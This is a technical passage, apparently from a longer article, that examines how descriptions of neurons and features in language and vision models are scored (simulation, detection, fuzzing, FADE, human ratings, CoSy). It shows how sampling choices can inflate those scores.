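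Shares and counts can diverge here too, as they did for AlexNet and ResNet. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each must keep active per token to keep its loss (the error in its predictions) from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The post measures how many neurons are in use, not how many jobs each has, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90% figure.

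In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker confirmation than it may sound, because they counted cases rather than neurons or poles, and looked at what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it.

| Source | What is counted | What passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
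| Cammarata | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | One mode, or one that dominates | A majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled contributions to the output | No two unrelated concepts at the same time | About 99% or more |

Different rules can give different counts for the same neuron, such as the one that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. On the output side, it contributes one concept, the name, in both cases, but an auditor who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated subjects. The imagined neuron for French cities and tax law would never count against the 99%, as long as it added only one concept at a time, because its activation can't be positive and negative at once.

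## How test examples are chosen for language-model scorers

The description of a unit in a language model is usually scored on a few dozen short passages. A scorer can't read millions of passages for every unit, and a random handful would rarely include one that activates it. Researchers therefore fill much of the test with passages on which the unit is active. This keeps the test small, but it also changes what the score measures, so a description that is far too broad can get a nearly perfect score.

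### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, outline the procedure, which runs roughly as follows for one GPT-2 neuron:

1. Run about 50,000 passages through the network and find those with the neuron's highest activations.
2. Show some of them to the explainer, GPT-4, with the activation of each token, and ask for a short description.
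3. Pick ten passages for the test, five with very high activations and five at random.
4. Give a second model, the simulator, the description and the ten passages without their activations. It predicts an activation for every token.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens.

Suppose a neuron's real activations on "The dog barked at the mail van" are 0, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The simulator is given only the description "dogs", so it predicts 10 for "dog" and 0 for every other word. The correlation is 0.94, and it would be the same if the simulator had predicted 5 for "dog", because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

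OpenAI said that the vast majority of its first descriptions scored poorly, though about a thousand neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or above. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched for mixtures of neurons that were easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718. Scores fell sharply as the network being described got larger.

The mixture of passages in step 3 is called *top-and-random sampling*. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), say that random passages alone would be better if the sample were large enough. But their test had only 640 tokens per feature, and a random sample of that size would probably miss the strong activations of all but the most common features. Atkinson and Feucht mention another reason to use the mixture. If a neuron responds to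 several unrelated things, no simple description will predict its activations well on random text, and the mixed score gives some idea of how well the method would do if that problem were solved.

Computing one correlation over both kinds of passage can be misleading, though. Suppose half the tokens come from top passages, where the real activations are 6 or 10 equally often, and half from random passages, where they are 0. A simulator that predicts 8 for every top-passage token and 0 for the rest gets a correlation of 0.94 without predicting any of the variation within a passage. Something like this happened in an early experiment with learned features. According to *Explainer autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats*, a forum summary of that work, the features beat every baseline on top passages and on random passages, but not when the two were combined. Activations along some directions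 in the network stayed high throughout a passage, so a description could separate top passages from random ones without explaining the differences between tokens.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler tests for sparse autoencoder features. These features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so predicting their activations mostly means predicting whether they are active at all.

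In detection, the scorer reads the description and five passages in shuffled order, and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. In fuzzing, it also sees five passages, but with some tokens marked, and judges whether every marked token fits the description. Neither test asks for a number for each token, which is why they cost less. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring with 100 passages per feature, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

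| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the tokens of its prompt, and providers of the best closed models did not reveal them. Researchers using those models had to pay for the token-by-token version, which cost about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

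The savings make a broader test possible. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. A test with only ten passages from the top of the range doesn't measure how well a description fits weaker activations.

The tests measure somewhat different things. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but 0.44 with detection scores. One description, of a feature that responds to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, but simulation requires working out which parts of the address activate the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but did worse than guessing on detection, at 0.43. It was right about the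 kind of word but too vague about the context.

Human ratings of 81 descriptions agreed best with fuzzing (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This is decent evidence that the tests that need less compute lose little accuracy, but the raters judged only how well a description fitted particular passages. They could still rate a description highly if it also fitted thousands of passages on which the feature is inactive.

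### What a half-active test does to a score

All three tests raise the share of active items far above its natural level. In the dog example, the unit is active on 5% of the 10,000 images. Suppose a researcher instead tests "dogs" on the 500 active images and a random 500 of the 9,500 inactive ones. Of the inactive images, 200 contain dogs, so the random sample will include about 10.5 dog images on average.

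| Metric | All 10,000 images | 500 active and 500 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.286 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correlation | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Precision almost doubles because the test now leaves out 19 of every 20 inactive images with dogs. Recall stays the same because it depends only on the active images. Accuracy becomes more useful, since "unicorns", which matches no images, would score 0.50 here instead of the 0.95 it scored on the full collection.

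For any unit, let *p* be the share of test items that are active, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of inactive items that fit the description. Then:

precision = *p* · *r* / (*p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

The effect is much larger for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 1 passage in 10,000, and its description fits 90% of the active passages and 1% of the others. On a test where half the passages are active, the description has a precision of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.945. In ordinary text, its precision is 0.009, so only about one in 112 passages that fit the description activates the feature.

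Testing on a mix of top-activating and random inputs can inflate scores and also make it harder to tell good descriptions from bad ones. In their extra-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues add wrong labels to a concept until it has twice as many labels as before, which should lower the score. On ordinary samples, correlation fell for 99.9% of units. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60.3%.

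For the dog unit, doubling the labels adds 400 wrong ones, nearly all on inactive images. This lowers the correlation from 0.42 to 0.29 over the full collection, but only from 0.46 to 0.42 on the half-active test, which leaves out most of the wrongly labelled images. A test of 50 items is even less sensitive. If a concept occurs in 1 of 1,000 inputs, its 25 random inputs will contain a wrong label about once in 40 tests. In the other 39, the broader description scores as well as the correct one unless a wrong label falls on one of the top inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that oversampling the top inputs makes correlation behave more like recall.

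Top-and-random sampling doesn't harm every metric. On units with known concepts, it raised the result for rank correlation from 0.09 to 0.34, though 0.34 is still poor. Over a full collection, rank correlation depends mostly on the order of thousands of inputs that barely activate the unit, and the sampling removes most of them.

### Retesting GPT-4's best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested published descriptions for this weakness in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

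They looked for two kinds of error. To find inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. To find activity that the description misses, they searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the description. They counted the neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

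The descriptions averaged a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0. The descriptions therefore contained information about their neurons, but on average more than a third of the inputs that fitted a description did not activate its neuron.

One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it was inactive when the day didn't follow "on", and it was active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. Another, described as responding to "small or minor changes", responded about as strongly to big or major ones. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions that missed some of a neuron's activity, and at least six of them missed activity on the opposite concept. Most of the missed activity, though, was on inputs unrelated to the description.

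Huang and colleagues use an example to explain how such descriptions got high scores. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would therefore usually get a perfect simulation score, although its precision is only 0.50 if both years are equally common. If the test sentences are instead generated from the description, about half of them contain "2001", which makes the error obvious.

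The F1 of 0.56 also depends on the choice of examples. Recall would change if the researchers had collected more or fewer missed inputs to compare with the generated ones. Counting every activation above zero also gives weak activations as much influence as strong ones, whereas simulation scores depend mostly on strong ones. The researchers found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but all 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that could hide a relationship. The precision of 0.64 is harder to dismiss, because the researchers checked the generated sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

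Their second experiment tested whether the neurons causally affect how GPT-2 XL uses the concepts. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers recorded the activations of certain neurons on that prompt and copied them into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as expected, out of 256 pairs for each template.

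They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, locations, names, time expressions and plurals, which cover about 27% of the GPT-4 descriptions. For each concept, they changed the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions linked to it most confidently, and compared the effect with changing the same number of random neurons. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description and the random ones did about equally well. The neurons chosen by description did better only on numbers, and even there, neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the task's own prompts did far better still.

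That last comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers used the test prompts to choose the better neurons. It still shows that more influential neurons existed and that GPT-4's descriptions didn't lead to them. The experiment is weaker evidence about any single description. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect description of a neuron would have failed that test.

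### Easy, hard and missing counterexamples

A test with plenty of inactive passages can still be too easy. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, used a version of the "don't stop" feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 100 activating passages are split evenly between "don't stop" and "won't stop", and the scorer makes no mistakes. The table gives its accuracy with two sets of 100 inactive passages.

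| Description | Random passages, none with "stop" | Passages with "stop" in other contexts |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 75% | 75% |

With random passages, the description that is too broad beats the one that is too narrow. With hard ones, the order is reversed.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages seldom contain the relevant word in another context, because most of their features are active on less than 0.1% of the text. They suggest taking counterexamples from passages that activate similar features. EleutherAI tried this, but its method didn't properly account for passages that activate both features. Counterexamples from similar features also make scores harder to compare between autoencoders, because a larger autoencoder may split one concept among many features. Its counterexamples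 would then be harder and its scores lower, even if its descriptions were just as good.

In fuzzing, the counterexamples are passages with the wrong tokens marked. EleutherAI marked random tokens, which ought to be easy to spot, but in its early tests the scorer "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". A low fuzzing score may therefore come from a weak scorer. In that test, 50 of the 70 passages were correctly marked, so a scorer that labeled every passage correct would have had an accuracy of 71%. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, on which the same scorer would get 50%.

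Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, avoid relying on one set of passages by reporting four measures:

- *Clarity* tests whether passages that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than random sentences do.
- *Responsiveness* tests whether real sentences that fit the description activate the feature more than those that don't.
- *Purity* tests how reliably the strongest activations on those real sentences fit the description.
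- *Faithfulness* tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 · AUC − 1|, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Purity is the area under the precision-recall curve. Faithfulness is the largest increase, over several settings, in the share of continuations that mention the concept, divided by the largest increase possible. If 10% of continuations mention the concept with the feature switched off and 40% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.30/0.90 = 0.33.

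The measures can separate faults that a single score would combine. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because few of the real sentences mentioned other belts. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts produces many sentences that don't activate the feature. Those sentences are hard counterexamples, like "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example.

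Puri and colleagues examined neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using descriptions from an explainer trained to get high simulation scores. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score were only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity.

The four measures also rank methods differently. The table gives averages for features of an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia is a public database of feature descriptions, TF-IDF picks words unusually frequent in the activating text, and the output-word method lists the ten words the feature promotes most.

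| Measure | Neuronpedia | TF-IDF | Output words | Puri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Word counting scores higher than Neuronpedia's descriptions on responsiveness but lower on purity, although both measures use the same sentences. The output-word method scores lowest on clarity and highest on faithfulness, as expected from a method that uses only the feature's effects. Puri and colleagues score highest on clarity, responsiveness and purity, but they had an advantage because they had used *FADE* to refine their prompts.

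How they chose sentences also affects the scores. For each feature, they took 50 sentences with the highest activations and 450 split equally among four lower bands. One of these bands was the top 5%, so about a third of the test sentences came from the top 5% of activations. The purity of 0.69 on this test therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary text.

They also dropped sentences that the judge rated as only partly expressing the concept, which removes some of the hardest cases. When GPT-4o rated sentences for Neuronpedia's descriptions, it rated 24,766 as partial and 19,716 as clear, so this rule would have dropped more than half of the sentences that showed any sign of the concept. The selection also depends on the judge, since GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's rating on only 45% of the partial cases.

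### Rare features and weighted samples

A random sample of ordinary text is a poor test of descriptions of rare features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 passages of 32 tokens would contain no active token about 73% of the time. A scorer that always answered "inactive" would then be 100% accurate, and even a description that left out Los Angeles would look perfect. For a feature that is active almost everywhere, the sample may instead contain no inactive text.

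A larger sample would solve this, but it would be expensive. Finding 100 active tokens would take about a million tokens of text, or 31,000 passages. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, detection on that many passages would cost about $184,000 per 100,000 features instead of $588, and nearly all of that would pay for passages where the feature is inactive.

Zhang and Wang prefer to keep the test balanced and make its questions harder. They show the scorer three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ask it to rank them. The score is the share of questions where the scorer gets the whole order right, so guessing gives 17%. They tried this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and middle levels. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, for 67 with predicting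 activations in fixed steps, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no tests. Yes-or-no tests were bound to do poorly here because the swap didn't change when the feature was active. Ranking is therefore a better test of activation strength, but it doesn't measure how often a description fits ordinary text where the feature is inactive.

Weighting can recover that information from a balanced sample. In the dog example, the 500 inactive test images represent 9,500, so each should count 19 times. The 10.5 dogs expected among them count as about 200, which returns precision to 0.50 and correlation to 0.42. The estimate is noisier than a full count because one more or one fewer dog in the sample changes the estimated total by 19. The typical error is about 60 dogs, so precision would usually fall between about 0.43 and 0.59.

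If a feature is active on 1 passage in 10,000 and half the test passages are active, each inactive passage would count 9,999 times as much as an active one. A single false match could lower precision from 1 to almost 0, and a test without one would show very little. Researchers can reduce this noise by oversampling inactive passages that are likely to fit the description, such as those with "stop" in other contexts, and giving each a smaller weight to compensate. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) uses this method, called importance sampling, to make human ratings affordable.

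## Published vision methods scored by one protocol

Researchers who develop a method for describing units in vision networks usually grade it themselves, and nearly every group has chosen a different test.

| Method | What its developers measured | What they tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Similarity to descriptions that people wrote | The image regions that most activate a unit |
| CLIP-Dissect | Similarity to the class name, and exact matches | Final-layer units |
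| INVERT | Exact matches with the class name | Final-layer units |
| FALCON | Which method's description raters preferred | Images that activate a unit strongly or weakly |
| Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) | Raters' opinion of how well the description fits | The images that most activate a unit |
| Linear Explanations | Correlation between real and predicted activations | A whole test set of images |

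The methods also differ. MILAN is a captioning model trained on human descriptions of units. CLIP-Dissect and FALCON use CLIP to match images with text, and INVERT picks the label with the highest AUC. DnD has a language model describe a unit's most activating images. Linear Explanations fits a weighted sum of concepts to the activations, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". MAIA uses a language model that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses about a unit before describing it.

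A claim that one of these methods beats another, such as MILAN over Network Dissection, may hold on only one measure. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN and compared its descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two phrases by comparing the vectors BERT assigns to their words. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35 and Network Dissection 0.25. The formulas of Mu and Andreas scored 0.01, perhaps partly because people don't describe pictures in phrases like "water or river, but not blue". MILAN was trained on human phrases about other networks. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

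*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) compared descriptions with class names instead, and which of the two methods scored higher depended on the text encoder. When a later study measured correlation with the activations of hidden units in ResNet-50, MILAN scored clearly lower, at 0.092 to 0.124. The comparison is imperfect because the MILAN paper used a version of Network Dissection that gets its labels from segmentation models.

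Even a single method can get very different headline scores. Oikarinen and Weng found that CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 random units. In the later study, CLIP-Dissect's mean correlation was about 0.15.

### The same test for every method

In that later study, *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and three co-authors tested nine methods on two networks trained on ImageNet. They took units from layer 4 of ResNet-50 and layer 11 of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and scored each description by correlation, one of the metrics that had passed both sanity checks.

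The first round of scoring was automated. SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, estimated whether each image in a test set showed the described concept. The score was the correlation between those estimates and the unit's activations. The table covers the seven methods tested with single-concept descriptions. Linear Explanations appears twice because it can learn from SigLIP's labels or from the dataset's own labels.

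| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear Explanations, dataset labels | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

Network Dissection probably did badly because Broden has no labels for animal species, which units in the late layers of ImageNet networks often respond to. The method was also designed for activation maps, but the ViT units have only one value per image.

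Longer descriptions usually scored higher. Linear Explanations rose from 0.241 to 0.377 on ResNet-50 when it could use several concepts. INVERT's three-concept formulas raised its score from 0.187 to 0.234 on ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 on the transformer. The method of La Rosa and colleagues, with one concept for each of five activation bands, scored 0.099 on ResNet-50, below Network Dissection's single label.

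The team then tested the five best methods with human raters, including the version of Linear Explanations that uses SigLIP's labels. For each network, they picked 100 units at random and tested five descriptions of each unit, for 1,000 in all. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a description and 15 images from ImageNet's validation set and selected those that showed the concept. The team tested each description on 180 images, with three raters per image.

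### Choosing which images to show

Labelling all 50,000 validation images for every description would have cost about $600,000, so the team needed to estimate each correlation from a small sample. Correlation is the average, over all images, of one product: the activation's distance from its mean times the concept label's distance from its mean, both in standard deviations. Here are the products for the dog unit:

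| Images | Number | Product for each image | Contribution to the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, dog | 200 | 21.4 | 0.427 |
| Active, no dog | 300 | −0.9 | −0.027 |
| Inactive, dog | 200 | −1.1 | −0.022 |
| Inactive, no dog | 9,300 | 0.05 | 0.044 |

The contributions add up to 0.42, and nearly all of it comes from 2% of the images. A random sample of 180 images would include only about four of these, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate a lot.

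Importance sampling draws images more often if their product is large, whether positive or negative. The labels aren't known in advance, so the team calculated the products from SigLIP's guesses. One draw in five is instead made uniformly at random from the whole collection. If SigLIP guessed every label correctly, about 119 of the 180 draws for the dog unit would be active dog images. These images would be about 33 times as common in the sample as in the collection, so each would count for about 1/33 in the average. Every image keeps at least a fifth of its normal chance of selection, so no image can have a weight above five. This avoids the very large weights that a half-active test of a rare feature would need.

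Poor guesses by SigLIP make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. In a simulation with 180 images and no rater errors, importance sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% for units whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was 27% with or without importance sampling.

### Pooling the ratings

The harder problem was that raters often made mistakes. In a trial on ten units with known concepts, they disagreed with ImageNet's labels 23% of the time. Some of these disagreements were probably errors or ambiguities in ImageNet, but the raters also worked fast, spending about 15 seconds on each set of 15 images and earning five cents for it.

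Suppose three such raters label all 10,000 images in the dog example, each making random errors on 23% of them. A majority vote would find 346 of the 400 dogs but also label 1,290 other images as dogs. The unit's correlation with "dogs" would drop from 0.42 to 0.16.

The team used Bayes' rule, rather than a majority vote, to estimate the probability that an image shows the concept. The estimate starts from a prior, the probability before anyone has rated the image. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23 = 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. One version of the score uses a prior of 5% for every image, and another uses SigLIP's estimate for each image.

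| "Yes" votes out of three | Prior of 5% | SigLIP estimate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

With the 5% prior, the dog unit's correlation would be 0.23. That is higher than a majority vote would give but only slightly more than half the true value, so rater errors probably account for some of the low scores in the study.

The SigLIP prior makes the scores more accurate when SigLIP is right, but it can also override the human raters. If SigLIP gives an 80% probability that an image shows a dog, one "yes" from three raters keeps the final probability above 50%. If SigLIP gives 99%, the final probability is still 73% after all three raters say no.

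In the trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description with the 5% prior, while the main study collected 540. This strongly supports using SigLIP, but the trial used ImageNet classes that the team considered fairly unambiguous, and SigLIP may be less reliable on vaguer descriptions.

### Who came first

The table gives the mean correlation over 100 units in each network.

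| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, 5% prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations has the highest score in every column. Oikarinen and his co-authors think this is because it was the only method in the study optimised to explain the whole range of activations. The other methods focus on the strongest activations, which raises correlation scores less.

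DnD and MAIA, the two methods built on large language models, did no better than simpler ones. The team gives two reasons. Both methods use strongly activating images, so their descriptions tend to be too specific to fit weaker activations. They are also inconsistent. MAIA produced the best description of one ResNet unit, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but labeled some others "Undetermined Selectivity". On the first attempt, it returned nothing for about 10 of the 100 ResNet units and 20 of the 100 transformer units, so the team had to run it again. MAIA would also take about 255 hours to describe every unit in the ResNet layer, compared with 55 for DnD and five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

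But the team replaced the original language model in both methods, using Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in DnD and GPT-4o instead of an early GPT-4 model in MAIA. The team argues that neither change should have hurt performance, which is plausible because both replacements were newer. The replacements date from 2024, though, so the study is weak evidence about how these methods would perform with current models.

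The scores also depend on the units tested, which all came from late layers of ImageNet networks. The team suggests that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes. Language-model methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because a feature's strongest activations may be enough to describe it. Some low scores probably come from units that no single phrase could describe, such as a ResNet unit that responds to both trains and invertebrates. By contrast, a unit in the transformer that seems to respond only to mountain goats had a description with a correlation above 0.5.

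### Does the winner have an unfair advantage?

SigLIP helped to write the winning descriptions, choose the images for testing them and judge the results. The sampling correction accounts for its role in choosing images, but its role in judging is more worrying. Averaged over the two networks, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.016 with the 5% prior and by 0.066 with the SigLIP prior. The SigLIP prior raises every method's score, but it raises the score of Linear Explanations most. That could be because SigLIP corrects rater errors, or because it agrees with descriptions it helped to write.

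With the 5% prior, the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the transformer), but its leads over INVERT, DnD and MAIA are. So the ratings alone give decent evidence that it beats those three methods, but not that it beats CLIP-Dissect. The tests treated the methods' scores as independent samples, but every method described the same units, so comparing scores unit by unit might have detected a smaller difference.

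Human raters never tested the version of Linear Explanations that learns from the dataset's labels. It would have been a useful check because it doesn't use SigLIP to write its descriptions. In the automated round, it scored well above CLIP-Dissect on the transformer (0.270 to 0.185) but slightly below it on ResNet-50 (0.179 to 0.190).

Another experiment doesn't use SigLIP as the judge. For each class in another dataset, such as Places365, the team found the ResNet-50 unit whose description was closest in meaning and measured how well that unit recognised the class. Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC on all three datasets, though it nearly tied with CLIP-Dissect on Places365 (0.727 to 0.726). This supports the ranking, but the margins are small.

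Oikarinen and Weng developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, which took the first two places. That doesn't mean they biased the comparison, since they also helped to develop DnD, which came last on average with the SigLIP prior. The bigger concern is the measure. There are good independent reasons to use correlation over all images, but it was always likely to favour the winner, Linear Explanations, which was designed to maximise something close to it.

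### What changed between versions

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues released an earlier version of the study that used fewer ratings and estimated a much lower rater error. That version's published averages combine the two priors, so the table combines them for the newer scores too.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Images per description | 90 | 180 |
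| Estimated rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Expected error of a score | 12% to 16% | 20% to 25% |
| Estimated cost without the new techniques | $108,000 | $90,000 |
| Actual cost | $720 | $2,160 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 | 0.163 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| INVERT | 0.122 | 0.106 |
| DnD | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| MAIA | 0.125 | 0.092 |

The newer version has three times as many ratings per description but a larger expected error. The 2025 trial used only five units with very clear concepts, such as lizards, so it probably made the raters look better than they were. The estimated savings also fell from a factor of 150 to about 40.

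All the scores fell, and MAIA went from third place to last. The top two methods kept their places, but the other three are too close to rank with confidence. The team reports standard errors of about 0.01 for ResNet-50 and up to 0.02 for the transformer.

Agreement between raters was low in the 2026 study. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the ResNet descriptions and 0.19 for the transformer ones. When three of the study's authors rated images for the ten trial units, kappa was 0.77. More careful raters could therefore raise agreement considerably, though trained people cost more than a third of a cent per image.

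### Testing descriptions on generated images

A researcher can also avoid human labels by making the test images to order. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a description in three steps:

1. Give the description to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and have it make a set of pictures.
2. Run these through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the unit's activations.
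3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The protocol uses two scores. One is AUC, with generated pictures ranked against control photographs. The other is mean activation difference, here divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

The protocol works only if a network responds to generated pictures much as it does to real ones. Kopf and colleagues checked this on final-layer units of four networks and found that generated pictures of a class activated its unit slightly more than real photographs did, though the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily. Correct class names had a mean AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

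They then compared MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of six networks.

| Network and training data | AUC: MILAN | AUC: CLIP-Dissect | AUC: INVERT | Difference: MILAN | Difference: CLIP-Dissect | Difference: INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
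| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four networks and ties on a fifth, but a poor result on DINO lowers its average to 0.88, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.89. CLIP-Dissect has the highest mean activation difference on five of the six networks. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the AUC results in its favour. Three of them also helped to develop INVERT, so this study has the same potential conflict of interest as the one that Linear Explanations won.

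MILAN scores low partly because it often produces descriptions that are hard for the image generator to turn into a picture, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". Kopf and colleagues respond that a good description should be understandable to people anyway. That is a fair criticism of "nothing", but "white areas" could accurately describe a unit in an early layer. All the methods they tested on ResNet-18 tended to score lower in earlier layers. This could be because the descriptions are worse there, or because textures and simple patterns are harder to generate.

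Generated images also favour narrow descriptions. Both of CoSy's scores are averages over the generated pictures, and the control photographs are the same for every description. The score for "dogs" is therefore a weighted average of the scores for the breeds in the pictures. A description naming only the highest-scoring breed must score at least as high as "dogs", and the test doesn't penalise it for leaving out the other breeds.

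Suppose the dog unit is active on half the images of each of ten breeds, with 40 images per breed, and responds to generated pictures in the same way. Then "beagle" and "dogs" get the same CoSy score, although over the full collection "dogs" correlates at 0.42 with the unit and "beagle" at only 0.13. If the unit responded slightly more strongly to beagles, the worse description would get the higher CoSy score. Descriptions that are too broad do score lower, because many generated pictures of "animals" would show cats or birds, which leave the unit inactive.

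### Where the two rankings agree

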